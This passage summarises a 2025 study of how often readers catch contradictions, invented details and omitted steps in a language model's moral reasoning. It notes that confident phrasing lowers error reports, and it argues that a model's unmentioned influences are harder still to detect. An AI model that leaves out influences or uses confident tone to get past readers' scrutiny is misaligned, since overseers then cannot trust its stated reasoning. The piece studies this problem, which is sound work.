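Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found that readers miss omitted steps more often than contradictions or invented details. Each of 800 people saw a picture and description of one social situation, with a model's moral verdict and its reasoning. Of those shown reasoning that contradicted itself, 69% reported an error, compared with 66% for reasoning with an invented detail, 39% for reasoning that left out an important step, and 15.5% for sound reasoning. Omissions were also the most common error in reasoning that six current models wrote themselves.

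People who missed an error in the reasoning rated their trust in the model at 3.12 on a seven-point scale, almost as high as people who had read sound reasoning (3.23). People who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99. Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). Rewriting the reasoning in a confident tone lowered the share of people who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5% but left trust unchanged. Both shares include people who read sound reasoning, so some of the drop could be due to fewer people reporting errors that weren't there.

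An influence that a model doesn't mention is also an omission, and probably harder to notice than the ones Park and colleagues made. They removed steps that the argument needed, which left a gap, but an unmentioned influence may not leave one. In the contract example, someone could check every line of the model's reasoning and find nothing wrong.
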